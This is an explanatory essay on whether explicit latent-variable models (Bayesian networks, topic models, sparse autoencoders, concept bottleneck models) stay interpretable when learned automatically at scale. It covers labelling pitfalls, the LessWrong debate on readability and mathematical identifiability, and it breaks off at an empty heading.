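# Does explicit latent structure stay interpretable once it is learned automatically at scale?

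## Models with explicit variables, and how the variables get their names

Most of today's AI systems are neural networks, which store what they learn in millions or billions of numerical weights. A single weight rarely stands for anything a person could name. Other models use separate variables, such as one for rain and one for a sprinkler, or one for each subject that a newspaper covers. A person can list these variables and follow the links between them. Explicit latent structure is a general term for such variables and links. In statistics, a latent variable is one that an analyst infers from data instead of measuring directly.

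Models with explicit variables have a reputation for being transparent by design, largely because of small examples that people wrote by hand. It is less clear how transparent they are when an automatic procedure chooses, links and names thousands or millions of variables.

### Five kinds of model

A Bayesian network is a set of variables joined by arrows, with a probability table or formula for each variable given those that point to it. The arrows may not form a loop. Pearl (2011), in *Bayesian Networks*, an encyclopedia entry that dates from 1997, uses an example with five variables. The season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler each affect whether the pavement is wet, and a wet pavement may be slippery. No arrow runs from the season to slipperiness, because the season matters only by way of the other variables. The probability of any complete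 state of affairs is then a product of five terms, where the bar means "given":

$$P(\text{season})\,P(\text{rain}\mid\text{season})\,P(\text{sprinkler}\mid\text{season})\,P(\text{wet}\mid\text{rain, sprinkler})\,P(\text{slippery}\mid\text{wet})$$

The arrows also distinguish observing a variable from setting it. Someone who sees the sprinkler on can infer that the season is dry and that it probably did not rain, but someone who turns the sprinkler on can infer neither. Pearl represents the act by deleting the arrow from season to sprinkler and fixing the sprinkler at "on". Setting a variable to a chosen value and watching what changes is called an intervention. To learn the network, a program estimates each table from the data and, if the arrows are unknown, also searches for an arrangement of arrows that fits.

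Topic models apply the same sort of probability to text. A topic is a probability distribution over words, and each document is a mixture of topics. An article about a railway accident, for example, might draw mostly on a transport topic and partly on a legal one. The most influential version is *Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (Blei, Ng and Jordan, 2003). When Hoyle, Goel and colleagues fitted this model with fifty topics to Wikipedia articles in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021), the five most probable words in one topic were "station", "line", "bridge", "railway" and "trains". They used Gibbs sampling, which first guesses at random which topic produced each word in each document. It then revises the guesses one at a time until words that tend to appear in the same documents are mostly assigned to the same topic.

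A probabilistic program is computer code that makes random choices and so defines a probability distribution over possible data. A cut-down version of the sprinkler example takes three lines:

```
rain      = true with probability 0.3
sprinkler = true with probability 0.1 if rain, otherwise 0.5
wet       = rain or sprinkler
```

Each run of the program produces one imaginary day. The pavement is wet on 65% of these days (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), and it rains on 30% of them, so the probability of rain given a wet pavement is 0.30/0.65, or about 0.46. Inference software does this kind of backward calculation for programs too complicated to work out by hand. Code can also loop or call itself, so the number of variables can change from one run to the next, which an ordinary Bayesian network does not allow. Usually a person writes the program and the software estimates the probabilities from data, but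 a search procedure or a language model can write the program instead.

The sparse autoencoder is a tool for looking inside a neural network that already exists. At each layer, the activity of a neural network is a long list of numbers, **x**. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this list as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Apart from a constant offset, the sum is, in the notation of Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*,

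$$\mathbf{x} \approx \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

Here **d**ⱼ is a dictionary entry and *z*ⱼ is the strength with which it contributes, which is zero for nearly all entries at any one moment. Training minimises the quantity

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[\,\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert \mathbf{z}\rVert_1\right]$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the strengths, which penalises solutions that use many entries, and λ sets its weight relative to the first. Some newer designs drop the second term and cap the number of active entries directly. Researchers call each dictionary entry a feature, and a feature fires when its strength is above zero. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, give the example of a feature whose examples all mention watermelons.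 Nothing in the objective refers to meaning, so researchers can only hope that compact reconstruction tends to produce features that match human concepts.

Concept bottleneck models start from human concepts instead. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier with two parts. The first predicts a list of named concepts from the input, and the second predicts the answer from those concepts alone. In one example, the first part takes a knee x-ray and estimates ten clinical variables, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the second uses them to grade the severity of arthritis. In another, the first part predicts 112 attributes of a bird, such as wing colour, and the second uses them to predict which of 200 species it belongs to. The training examples are labelled with both the right answer and the right value for each concept.

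### How much of the model a person writes

Bayesian networks can be built with any degree of automation, so they are useful for seeing what changes as automation increases. A person can specify the whole network by hand, as Heckerman (1996) does for credit-card fraud in *A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks*. The variables in this small network are fraud, a recent purchase of gas, a recent purchase of jewelry, and the age and sex of the card holder. The modeller draws an arrow from each cause to its immediate effects, then fills in the probabilities as degrees of belief. Every part of the network has a meaning because the modeller had a reason to include it.

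In the next stage, a person still chooses the variables and the arrows, but the numbers come from data. The fraud network keeps its shape, and card records are now used to estimate how often a thief buys jewelry. The estimates may surprise the modeller, but each table still describes the same variables. Concept bottleneck models mostly belong here, since a person chooses the concepts and requires all information to pass through them, but training also determines how the concepts combine. For birds, Koh and colleagues combined the concepts with a single layer of weights, which can be read as a table of how much each attribute counts for each species. For knees, they used a small three-layer neural network, which is harder to read even with only ten inputs.

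In the last stage, an algorithm learns the links, and often the variables, from data. The number of possible networks grows too fast with the number of variables for anyone to compare them all. *A survey of Bayesian Network structure learning* (Kitson, Constantinou and colleagues, 2021) lists 3 possible networks for two variables, 543 for four, 29,281 for five and about 787 billion for eight. The 74 algorithms it covers therefore take shortcuts. Some test which variables are statistically independent of each other and rule out links accordingly. Others score candidate networks and move step by step towards better ones. In topic models and sparse autoencoders, the variables themselves are learned from the data. A person chooses how many there will be and how sparsely the model uses them, and the fitting procedure determines what each one is.

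"At scale" can refer to the number of variables, the amount of data, or the number of names and explanations to be written. Kitson and colleagues mention Bayesian networks with thousands of variables, and the dictionaries that Tian and colleagues examined hold up to a million features. Krakovna (2016), in *Building Interpretable Models*, notes that an unrestricted Bayesian network over many variables can be hard to interpret, even though nothing in its structure is hidden. As for data, Korznikov and colleagues trained each of their autoencoders on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). More data can make a small model more reliable without adding variables to interpret. Explanations can also be produced in large numbers. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, audited a project in which the language model GPT-4 had written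 explanations for some 300,000 neurons, the individual units of an older language model, GPT-2 XL. These three kinds of scale need not go together. A fifty-topic model of Wikipedia has a great deal of data but few variables, and one person can name all the topics in an afternoon.

### Where the names come from

The simplest way to name a variable is to use its column heading in the data. Heckerman analysed a survey of 10,318 Wisconsin high-school seniors with five columns: sex, socioeconomic status, IQ, parental encouragement and plans to attend college. Each column became a node in a Bayesian network and kept its heading. Whether an IQ score measures intelligence is a question about the survey rather than the network. The names of measured variables therefore come with the data, but the arrows, and any hidden nodes that the analyst or the algorithm adds, remain in doubt.

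Heckerman's example raises both kinds of doubt. The two best networks without hidden nodes differed only in the direction of the arrow between parental encouragement and IQ, and Heckerman found either direction plausible. Whether more data could settle the direction is a question of identifiability, which has a mathematical answer. Heckerman was also suspicious of the arrow from socioeconomic status to IQ in both networks, and so tried networks with one extra, unmeasured node. Two of these scored equally well, and much better than any network without the extra node. In one, the hidden node is a common cause of status and IQ, and Heckerman suggests that it might be parent "quality". The other network is the same except that the arrow between the hidden node and status is reversed, and there the node only helps the model represent the order of the status levels ("low", "lower middle", "upper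 middle" and "high").

The topics in a topic model are usually named by a person, who reads each topic's most probable words in the finished model and thinks of a heading that covers them. A topic with the words "album", "band", "music", "song" and "released" is easy to name. Another model that Hoyle and colleagues fitted to the same Wikipedia articles had a topic beginning "spore", "basidia", "spores", "mycologist" and "hyphae", which is just as clear to a biologist but less clear to other readers. They describe a topic's coherence as a sense among human readers that a set of words points to an identifiable category. The evidence for a name is thin in one respect, because the reader typically judges a topic by its first five or ten words, and the vocabulary for the Wikipedia models had roughly 40,000.

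When there are too many variables for people to read, a language model names them. In the standard procedure for features, as Tian and colleagues describe it, a program collects passages that activate a feature, a language model writes a short description of what they have in common, and a second language model tries to predict from that description where the feature will activate in other text. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) uses a similar routine, starting from the passages that activate a feature most strongly, and describes the labels as "brief interpretability anchors, not as definitive names for model circuits".

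The caution seems right, because a language model can write a fluent label that fits the examples it was shown and little else. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports on a feature that Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features and their machine-written descriptions, described as web development instructions. Texts that a language model wrote to match this description did not activate the feature. Texts written to match a narrower description, which named the programming language Dart and some of its components, activated it strongly. Tian and colleagues saw a similar problem when they had a language model imitate a feature's examples. Adding machine-written descriptions to the prompt made the imitations less likely to activate the feature. They suspect that the descriptions were often too general.

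In concept bottleneck models, each variable is given a name before training, which then pushes the variable to match it. How strongly it does so depends on the training scheme, and Koh and colleagues compared three. The first trains the concept predictor and the answer predictor separately, both using the true concept values. The second trains the concept predictor first, then trains the answer predictor on its predictions. The third trains both together, minimising a weighted sum of the error on the final answer and the error on the concepts. Joint training can let a variable drift from its name where that improves the final answer. For birds, the best joint model gave the concept error a weight of only 0.01, though its concept predictions stayed accurate. A variable can also match its name and still carry other information, a problem known as leakage. *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept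 Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) traces leakage to the use of graded probabilities instead of yes-or-no values.

The accuracy of an imposed label also depends on the annotations used to train the variable. The bird annotations were noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labeled as having black wings. A variable trained this way is named after something visible in a photograph, but it has learned to predict something closer to "belongs to a species that usually has black wings".

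### What a label claims

The label is usually idle in the calculation itself. The sprinkler network would give the same answers with random strings in place of its names, as Wentworth points out in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022). It is better to think of a label as a claim that somebody makes about the variable, and a claim can be false. Someone who labels a variable "dog" in fact claims four things:

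1. The variable is on when the text is about dogs.
2. It is off when the text is not about dogs.
3. Both of these hold on new text, which nobody consulted when choosing the label.
4. Changing the variable has the effect that the name implies.

Huang and colleagues give the first two a strict form. They take an explanation to mean that the neuron fires on every string in a particular set and on no others. For "years between 2000 and 2003", the set includes both "2001" and "the year before 2002". Even this explanation is ambiguous, because "between" may or may not include 2000 and 2003, and most labels are vaguer.

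The third claim is the reason for testing on data held back from training. Koh and colleagues tested their concept predictions this way and found an average error of about 3% for birds. They warn that a model that has learned the wrong cue will still pass if the held-back data have the same quirks as the training data. For example, a variable called "bone spur" that responds to some peculiarity of one hospital's x-ray machine would seem accurate until somebody tried it at another hospital.

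The fourth claim means different things for different models. In Pearl's network, the label "sprinkler" implies something about the world, namely that turning on the actual sprinkler makes the pavement wet. Koh and colleagues claim less for their concepts. They imagine a model that predicts arthritis partly from swelling, where swelling does not cause arthritis. If a doctor corrects the model's value for swelling, its prediction should change, and probably improve, but inducing swelling in the patient would not change the arthritis grade. For a neuron or a feature, the claim is again about what happens inside the model. Huang and colleagues propose a test with prompts such as "The year after 2023 is". The experimenter runs the network on this prompt, but gives a neuron labelled "years" the value it takes when the network processes a different year. If the label is causally right, the network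 should output the year after the substituted one.

Some recent benchmarks score several of these claims at once. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can find the feature for a given concept. It scores a feature on how prominently it fires on text about the concept, how well its activation separates such text from confusable text, and whether boosting it steers the model towards the concept. The overall score is the plain average of the three, so a feature that does very well on the first two but has no causal effect could still get about two thirds of the marks.

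The first two claims can fail separately, which is easy to miss. In a made-up example, 1,000 of 100,000 passages are about dogs. A feature fires on 600 passages, 540 of which are about dogs.

| | About dogs | Not about dogs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Feature silent | 460 | 98,940 | 99,400 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Precision is the share of firings that fit the label, here 540/600, or 0.90. Recall is the share of dog passages on which the feature fires, here 540/1,000, or 0.54, so the feature misses nearly half of them. Accuracy would hide these misses. The feature agrees with the label on 99.5% of passages, but a feature that never fired would agree on 99%. (Huang and colleagues swap the terms "precision" and "recall", because they treat the label as the prediction and the neuron's behaviour as the truth.)

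A person or language model naming this feature might see only the twenty passages on which it fires most strongly. If the 60 mistaken firings are weak ones, all twenty passages are about dogs, and "dog" is the obvious label. The 460 missed passages cannot appear, because the list contains only passages on which the feature fires. Adding a few random passages hardly helps. The score that came with GPT-4's neuron explanations used ten passages, five with the strongest activations and five drawn at random, and Huang and colleagues show that such a sample will rarely contain the cases that a neuron misses. In the dog example, five random passages have about a 2.3% chance of including any of the 460. Finding the misses requires searching specifically for passages about dogs. Huang and colleagues did the equivalent by asking a language model for words and phrases that fit each explanation and placing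 them in sentences.

Low recall does not show whether the label or the feature is at fault. The feature may fire only on pet dogs, in which case the label "pet dogs" would fix most of the problem. Or another feature may fire in its place in some cases, which Tian and colleagues describe as feature absorption. A general feature such as "math" fails to fire where a more specific one such as "algebra" does, because the pressure for sparsity favors using one feature where two would apply. If a separate "poodle" feature has absorbed the poodles, the accurate label for the first feature is "dogs, except poodles", which would be hard to guess from twenty passages about labradors. Even a label with perfect precision and recall would leave the fourth claim untested, since the rest of the model may not use the feature, and finding out whether it does requires an intervention.

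## The dispute over whether explicit models stay readable

Researchers worried about misleading labels long before computers could learn millions of variables. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) criticized AI researchers for giving parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL, which he called "wishful mnemonics". A researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate. McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 instead, and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 carries out some part of understanding.

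Paine's (2009) column on McDermott's paper *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* notes that McDermott spent three pages on the "is a" link, which programmers used to record facts such as "happiness is a state of mind". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, retells this case in *Truly Part Of You*. If STATE-OF-MIND is renamed G1073, the fact becomes IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which looks much less impressive. Yudkowsky then renames everything, which leaves G1071(G1072, G1073). He argues that nobody could tell whether this is about happiness or hamburgers, because the English names can't be recovered once they are deleted.

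Readers can't restore the deleted labels because nothing else in the program related to happiness. Some learned models do better on this test. For example, any reader could restore a deleted heading for a topic containing the words "album", "band" and "song". Readers have much less information for naming a hidden node that is connected only to other hidden nodes.

### Wentworth's argument

In June 2022 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, applied the renaming test to explicit models in general in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, a post on the forum LessWrong. His argument has two premises.

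The first is that the labels don't affect what the code computes, so the code for the sprinkler network could equally well describe sleep. The season would affect room temperature and exercise, and these would affect the next day's productivity through sleep quality.

Wentworth's second premise defines interpreting a model as connecting its internal quantities to things outside it. In a neural network, a typical success would be finding a neuron that responds reliably and specifically to trees. In a Bayesian network, the equivalent is removing the labels and working out what each node stands for. Wentworth concludes that people are no better at this for Bayesian networks than for neural networks, and no better at checking whether a node labelled "tree" represents trees than at checking whether a neuron does. On this view, it is even lucky that neural networks are winning, because their parts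 have no labels that could mislead people into thinking they understand them.

Some readers rejected the first premise. They said that removing the names from a model of a known process turns it into a model of an unknown one. This seems right for measured variables, whose names come from the data.

*Bayesian Networks Aren't Necessarily Causal* gives an example of how much such names can add. It starts with a table recording, for each of 140,000 days, whether it rained, whether the sprinkler was on, and whether the pavement was wet and slippery. A textbook procedure turns the table into a Bayesian network by adding one variable at a time, and the result depends on the order. Starting with rain gives a sensible network, but starting with wetness gives one in which wet pavements cause rain. Both networks reproduce the table and put the probability of rain at 1/4, but they predict different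 effects from interventions. In the second network, keeping the pavement dry with a tarpaulin would make rain less likely.

One commenter favoured the sensible network because it needs eight numbers rather than nine. Another kept the table but changed "wet" to "camping", "sprinkler" to "swimming", "slippery" to "s'mores" and "rain" to "tired". With these names, the nine-number network is the believable one, because in the simpler network tiredness and swimming cause camping. The data are identical in both stories, so a reader who prefers one network is relying on the names. That supports Wentworth's first premise, since the knowledge is in the names and the calculation doesn't use it. It also shows that a name can carry information when somebody has measured the thing it refers to, which is not the case for variables that an algorithm invents.

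### What structure gives without names

The second premise is easier to dispute. People also call a model interpretable when they can follow how its parts combine, whatever the parts stand for. This structural interpretability is different from naming interpretability, which is knowing what in the world each part corresponds to. For example, a programmer can recognise a Fourier transform, a standard calculation that splits a signal into waves, in code full of meaningless variable names, and replace it with a library routine. Wentworth's argument is about naming, so even if it succeeds, explicit models could still have an advantage in structural interpretability.

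Reading a model's explicit structure can also help correct a misleading name for one of its parts. Suppose a hand-written "tree detector" looks for green pixels. Anyone who reads the rule can predict that it will fail in a deciduous forest in winter. One reply denied that this makes the detector interpretable, because it is a mistake to interpret it as detecting trees. But the reader discovers that mistake by reading the rule. The reader can do so because the rule is short and everyone knows what a green pixel is. Rules deep inside a large learned model may be long and may use unfamiliar concepts.

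Another commenter argued for structure with a thought experiment. If researchers found that a neural network was running a known algorithm for Bayesian inference on an enormous Bayesian network, that would be a huge advance, even if nobody could read the Bayesian network. Someone who uses a Bayesian network from the start already has this advance. The inference algorithm also limits what the system can do, because the system has to build its answers out of local probabilities. The respondent partly agreed, but said that a Bayesian network and a neural network, taken by themselves, are both circuits in which each unit depends directly only on certain others, so the gain comes mainly from knowing the inference algorithm.

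That is a real gain, but it doesn't make the whole model easy to follow. If each variable in a network has three arrows pointing to it, an answer can depend on up to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 variables three steps back and 59,049 variables ten steps back. A reader could check any one of the probability tables and still be unable to explain the network's answer in a way a person could understand.

How people train a model may matter as much as its form. Designers know more about a system when they train each piece for a job they have specified, and work out themselves how the pieces fit together, than when they optimise the whole system for its final output. A concept bottleneck model can be built either way, since its two parts can be trained separately or together. The person who raised this point thought that training pieces separately could let developers build larger systems before something went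 badly wrong, though those systems might perform much worse. But the participants in that exchange ended up agreeing that a learned probabilistic model differs from a neural network mostly in degree.

A researcher in probabilistic programming was more hopeful. Designers can choose the language in which a search procedure writes its programs. If every part of that language has a known meaning, so does every part of a learned program. Existing systems for handwritten characters and for time series work this way. Language models might provide names for the larger pieces of a program, and researchers were already using them to make deliberately obscured code readable.

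The sceptical reply was that a language of pen strokes suits handwriting, but a model of the whole world would have to include everything from "tires are usually black" to the hunch that a certain inequality will help with a certain kind of maths problem. Such a model might be a billion times more complicated than the one for handwriting, and it is hard to see how to put English labels on all the hunches of a good physicist. So a designed language can provide structural interpretability, but only for what its designers understood well enough to cover.

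### The argument from size

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, commented under Wentworth's post that its point is true and important but its title is too strong. Suppose a neural network needs N unlabelled numbers to solve a problem, and a probabilistic program needs M. If M is 5 and N is 5,000, the probabilistic program is obviously easier to interpret. If M is a trillion and N is a quadrillion, the ratio is the same, but nobody can read either. Byrnes expects that a probabilistic program with general, human-like abilities would have billions of unlabelled nodes and connections inferred from data. At one minute per node, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need more than 8,000 years to look at a billion nodes.

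M also might not be much smaller than N. Someone replying to Byrnes predicted that flexible probabilistic programs, which add variables as the data require, would need about as many numbers as neural networks do. On this view, a model can be much smaller only when the modellers understand the process well enough to constrain the model heavily, as in a physics experiment, or when the data are so noisy that a simple model captures everything that can be learned from them.

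A program-synthesis researcher answered with examples of real systems, including decision trees that imitate trained networks and a learned program that had matched the best character-by-character language models of its day. When asked whether anything similar had matched the largest models of 2022, the researcher didn't know of a case. The questioner suspected that a decision tree imitating GPT-3 would be hard to interpret anyway, because you could trace any single decision back through the tree but couldn't predict what the tree would do in a new situation without running it. The researcher thought that being able to trace a decision was already a victory, and that the same complaint applies to any large piece of software.

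Large software is the best counterexample to the claim that size alone makes a model unreadable. The researcher in probabilistic programming named three examples: the Unity game engine, which simulates a physical world; RenderMan, Pixar's software for computing how light forms an image; and GLEAMviz, an epidemic simulator. Perhaps no one person fully understands any of them, but people can find their way around them far better than around a trained neural network.

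This argument is convincing for hand-written simulators, but they are readable because people wrote them piece by piece, and somebody understood each piece at the time. In *The key difference, if any, between Stan and Deep Learning*, a discussion among users of the probabilistic programming language Stan, one contributor similarly warns that Bayesian models can be "utterly opaque" unless their authors write them to be understood. Wentworth extended the original argument to hand-written code. Variables in large programs do drift away from what their names suggest, and many ordinary bugs are cases of this. Wentworth added that, for a given size, the problem is much more severe in automatically generated systems. The person who cited the simulators granted that automatic methods were still in their infancy, so the examples don't show whether a learned program of that size would be as well organised.

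### Whether inscrutability was inevitable

Models may be hard to interpret mainly because of their subject matter rather than their form, as the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn argued on LessWrong in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023). People write about things that exist, things that might exist and things that could not exist. A model that predicts all this text well has to represent an understanding of the whole world, whether it uses matrices or something else. 1a3orn therefore expects any model that predicts text as well as the Transformer, the standard design for language models, to be very hard to interpret at first.

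One commenter on *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* thought this came close to self-contradiction, because interpreting a neural network means translating it into something more abstract and formal. Anyone who believes this is possible must also believe that an explicit equivalent of the network exists, and can reasonably wish that people had built it directly. However, 1a3orn can accept that the equivalent exists. It might have a billion parts, and training a network first might be the only practical way to find it.

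Cole Wyeth made a more mathematical case in May 2025, in *Glass box learners want to be black box*. Wyeth thinks a fairly short algorithm for intelligence is possible, but that it would come to look like noise as it learned and modified itself. Wyeth calls this "intuitive speculation", but supports it partly with a theorem Shane Legg published in 2006. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Legg proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to a given complexity must be about that complex itself.

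The core of the proof is short. Take any program *p* that predicts the next digit in a sequence of zeros and ones, and build a sequence *s* that always does the opposite:

$$s_{k+1} = 1 - p(s_1,\dots,s_k)$$

The predictor is wrong at every step, so it never learns *s*. But a program that produces *s* needs only a copy of *p* and a few fixed instructions, of length *c*, so *K*(*s*) is at most *K*(*p*) + *c*. If *p* learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*, then *s* must be more complex than *n*, and therefore

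$$K(p) > n - c$$

The theorem rules out a small predictor that can learn everything, but a large predictor could still be orderly, as a good encyclopedia is. It also requires success on every sequence up to a given complexity, including those designed to make the predictor fail, and real-world data may be easier to predict. Wyeth's other mathematical point is more relevant to readability. A perfectly compressed object looks like noise, because any visible pattern would allow further compression. If so, a model that people can read would have to be somewhat longer than the shortest possible version.

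A commenter on *Glass box learners want to be black box* asked advocates of readable AI whether programmers are supposed to write facts such as "tires are usually black" into the source code. If so, the code will be horrendously long, because the world is complicated. Otherwise, the code must define a learning algorithm that finds such facts. That algorithm may be short and clear, but the one that produced GPT-3 was too, and that did not make GPT-3 readable.

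A longer LessWrong discussion in August 2025 was about whether inscrutability had always been inevitable. It opened with the same dilemma and an example of what a huge causal graph without labels would contain: "Node 484280985 connects to Node 687664334 with weight 0.034".

The best answer in that discussion was that a program could do much of the inspection, so no one would have to read the whole graph. Few people expected to write the facts by hand, but they could have hoped for a learning algorithm that stores every concept in a known format and uses it in known ways, even if there were a billion concepts. A tool that works on one concept should then work on the rest, although the format would not tell anyone what concept number 484,280,985 means. A related answer came from computer security, where engineers get reliable software by restricting how they build it. Proving things about a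 program written in a clean formal language is often fairly easy, but it is very hard for an arbitrary file from the internet.

Other participants would have accepted an unreadable model of the world as long as the system's goals were readable and separate from it. But the goals have to refer to things such as humans or kindness. Somebody would have to find those concepts inside the unreadable model, and the system's concept of kindness might differ slightly from ours. There would be fewer variables to name, but a mistake about any of them could be serious.

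### Predictions that an experiment could check

If Wentworth's argument is right, people should be about equally bad at working out what the parts of an unlabelled learned Bayesian network and a neural network of similar size stand for. Experiments that replace names with aliases test part of this. Defenders of structure predict that, even without names, readers of the explicit model will be better at tracing an error to its source or saying what would change if someone altered one part. Both predictions could be right, in which case explicit structure would help readers with these tasks but not with identifying what the parts stand for.

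Testing the argument from size would require explicit models and neural networks that do the same task equally well, at several levels of difficulty. Byrnes would expect the explicit model to lose its readability advantage as its number of parts grows, even if it always has fewer parts than the network. The reply to Byrnes implies that the two numbers of parts will be of the same order of magnitude except on simple, well-understood or very noisy problems. If a known format is as useful as its supporters hope, automatic tools should do about as well on a million concepts as on a thousand. A single model that people could read from the start, and that predicted text as well as a Transformer, would refute 1a3orn's prediction.

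## What mathematics says data can settle

Part of this dispute doesn't need an experiment. A quite different set of variables might fit the data equally well, so it makes sense to ask whether the data favour a learned variable over the alternatives before asking whether people can interpret it.

### Identifiability

A model is identifiable if unlimited data would leave only one possible setting of its unknown quantities. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, write this as a condition on any two settings, θ₁ and θ₂:

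$$P_{\theta_1}(x)=P_{\theta_2}(x)\ \text{for every } x \;\Rightarrow\; \theta_1=\theta_2$$

In other words, different settings never produce exactly the same data in the long run.

They illustrate this with a coin. A real coin has one unknown, its probability of heads, and enough tosses will reveal it. Suppose instead that a computer simulates the coin by drawing a number from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads whenever the number is above zero. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives heads 69% of the time, and so does a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 4. No algorithm can determine the mean from the heads and tails alone.

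Complete uniqueness is usually unattainable, so theorists aim for uniqueness up to a stated ambiguity. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, define identifiability relative to the class of models under consideration, the differences between models that can be ignored, and the true model. A claim that a method's features are "identifiable" is therefore incomplete on its own.

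### Which way the arrows point

Suppose three variables, A, B and C, are each 0 or 1, A is 1 half the time, and each arrow passes its value on with probability 0.8 and flips it otherwise. In the chain A→B→C, the probability that all three are 1 is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32. All three agree 64% of the time, A and C are each the odd one out 16% of the time, and B is the odd one out 4% of the time.

The reversed chain, A←B←C, starts from C, and the fork, A←B→C, starts from B. Both can give every combination of values the same probability as the original chain, A→B→C, so no amount of data will distinguish the three diagrams.

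In the collider A→B←C, A and C are independent causes of B. If each is 1 half the time, they match 50% of the time, however B responds to them. In the chains and the fork they match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, and a few hundred observations would show the difference. Once B is known, learning about one cause in a collider changes the odds of the other. For example, if the pavement is wet and it hasn't rained, the sprinkler was probably on. In the chains and the fork, knowing A doesn't help predict C once B is known.

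Graphs that imply the same independences are Markov equivalent. In 1990, Verma and Pearl, and also Frydenberg, gave a simple test for this, which *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Deciding Markov Equivalence of Directed Cyclic Graphical Models* (2013) restates. Two graphs without loops are equivalent exactly when they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same colliders whose two causes are not linked. *Equivalence class selection of categorical graphical models* (2021) notes that observation alone cannot separate equivalent graphs when the variables have a fixed list of values, as these do.

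This explains why Heckerman's two networks with a hidden node fitted the Wisconsin survey equally well. Reversing the arrow between that node and status turns a fork into a chain, so a bigger survey would not have separated the two networks. But a large enough survey can settle the direction of the arrow between parental encouragement and IQ if sex has an arrow to encouragement and no link to IQ. An arrow from IQ to encouragement then creates a collider, and the opposite arrow doesn't.

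Equivalent graphs still disagree about interventions. Suppose that somebody forces B to be 1 in the three-variable example:

| True graph | Chance that A is 1 | Chance that C is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A→B→C | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| A←B←C | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| A←B→C | 0.8 | 0.8 |

One experiment on B is enough here. Without experiments, the number of candidates depends heavily on the type of graph. For ten variables, *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models* (2013) reports an average of only 3.731 graphs per equivalence class. But Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman point out in *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* (2025) that such averages count every graph equally, and that most possible graphs are dense with arrows. People expect real causal systems to be sparse, and the 2025 paper proves that the classes grow exponentially for sparse random graphs.

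Reversing an arrow between two variables leaves the data unchanged if no other arrow points to either variable. If a network contains 20 such pairs with no variable in common, an analyst can reverse each arrow separately, which gives at least 2²⁰, or about a million, equivalent networks. With hidden common causes, equivalent networks can differ even in which variables are linked.

### Rotation and reordering

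When a model has hidden variables, the data may not settle even what those variables are, a question that doesn't arise in a Bayesian network of measured variables. Factor analysis, a statistical method that explains many measurements by a few hidden quantities, has had this problem for decades.

Suppose that pupils take four tests. Arithmetic and algebra scores are each 0.8 times a pupil's maths ability plus some noise, and reading and spelling scores are each 0.8 times verbal ability plus some noise. The two abilities, *m* and *v*, are independent and Gaussian (they follow bell curves), with variance 1. Now turn the pair by 45 degrees:

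$$g=\frac{m+v}{\sqrt2},\qquad l=\frac{m-v}{\sqrt2}$$

The new factors are general ability, *g*, and a leaning towards maths over words, *l*. They are also independent and Gaussian with variance 1. The table gives the weight of each factor in each test under the two accounts.

| Test | Maths | Verbal | General | Leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.8 | 0 | 0.566 | 0.566 |
| Algebra | 0.8 | 0 | 0.566 | 0.566 |
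| Reading | 0 | 0.8 | 0.566 | −0.566 |
| Spelling | 0 | 0.8 | 0.566 | −0.566 |

The covariance of arithmetic and algebra is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 in the first account and 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.64 in the second. For arithmetic and reading it is 0 in the first and 0.32 − 0.32 = 0 in the second. Means and covariances determine a Gaussian distribution, so testing more pupils will never show whether they have two separate abilities or one general ability and a leaning. Rotating the factors by any other angle would fit equally well. Hyvärinen and colleagues also explain the problem by counting. Ten tests have 55 distinct variances and covariances, but with ten factors the table of weights has 100 unknown entries.

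Analysts usually pick one of the rotations by rule. *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) mentions varimax, a popular rule for getting a simple table. Here it would select maths and verbal ability, because that table has more zeros. The result is easier to read, but the simplicity comes from the rule, since the other table fits the data equally well.

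Reordering is harmless by comparison. *K* topics can be numbered in *K*! ways (6 for three topics, about 3 × 10⁶⁴ for fifty), and every numbering gives the documents the same probability. The railway topic keeps the same words whatever its number. The ambiguity matters only when a researcher compares two runs, since topic 7 in one run may have nothing to do with topic 7 in the other. Rescaling is similarly harmless in a sparse dictionary, because doubling an entry and halving its strength leaves the sum unchanged.

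### An impossibility theorem

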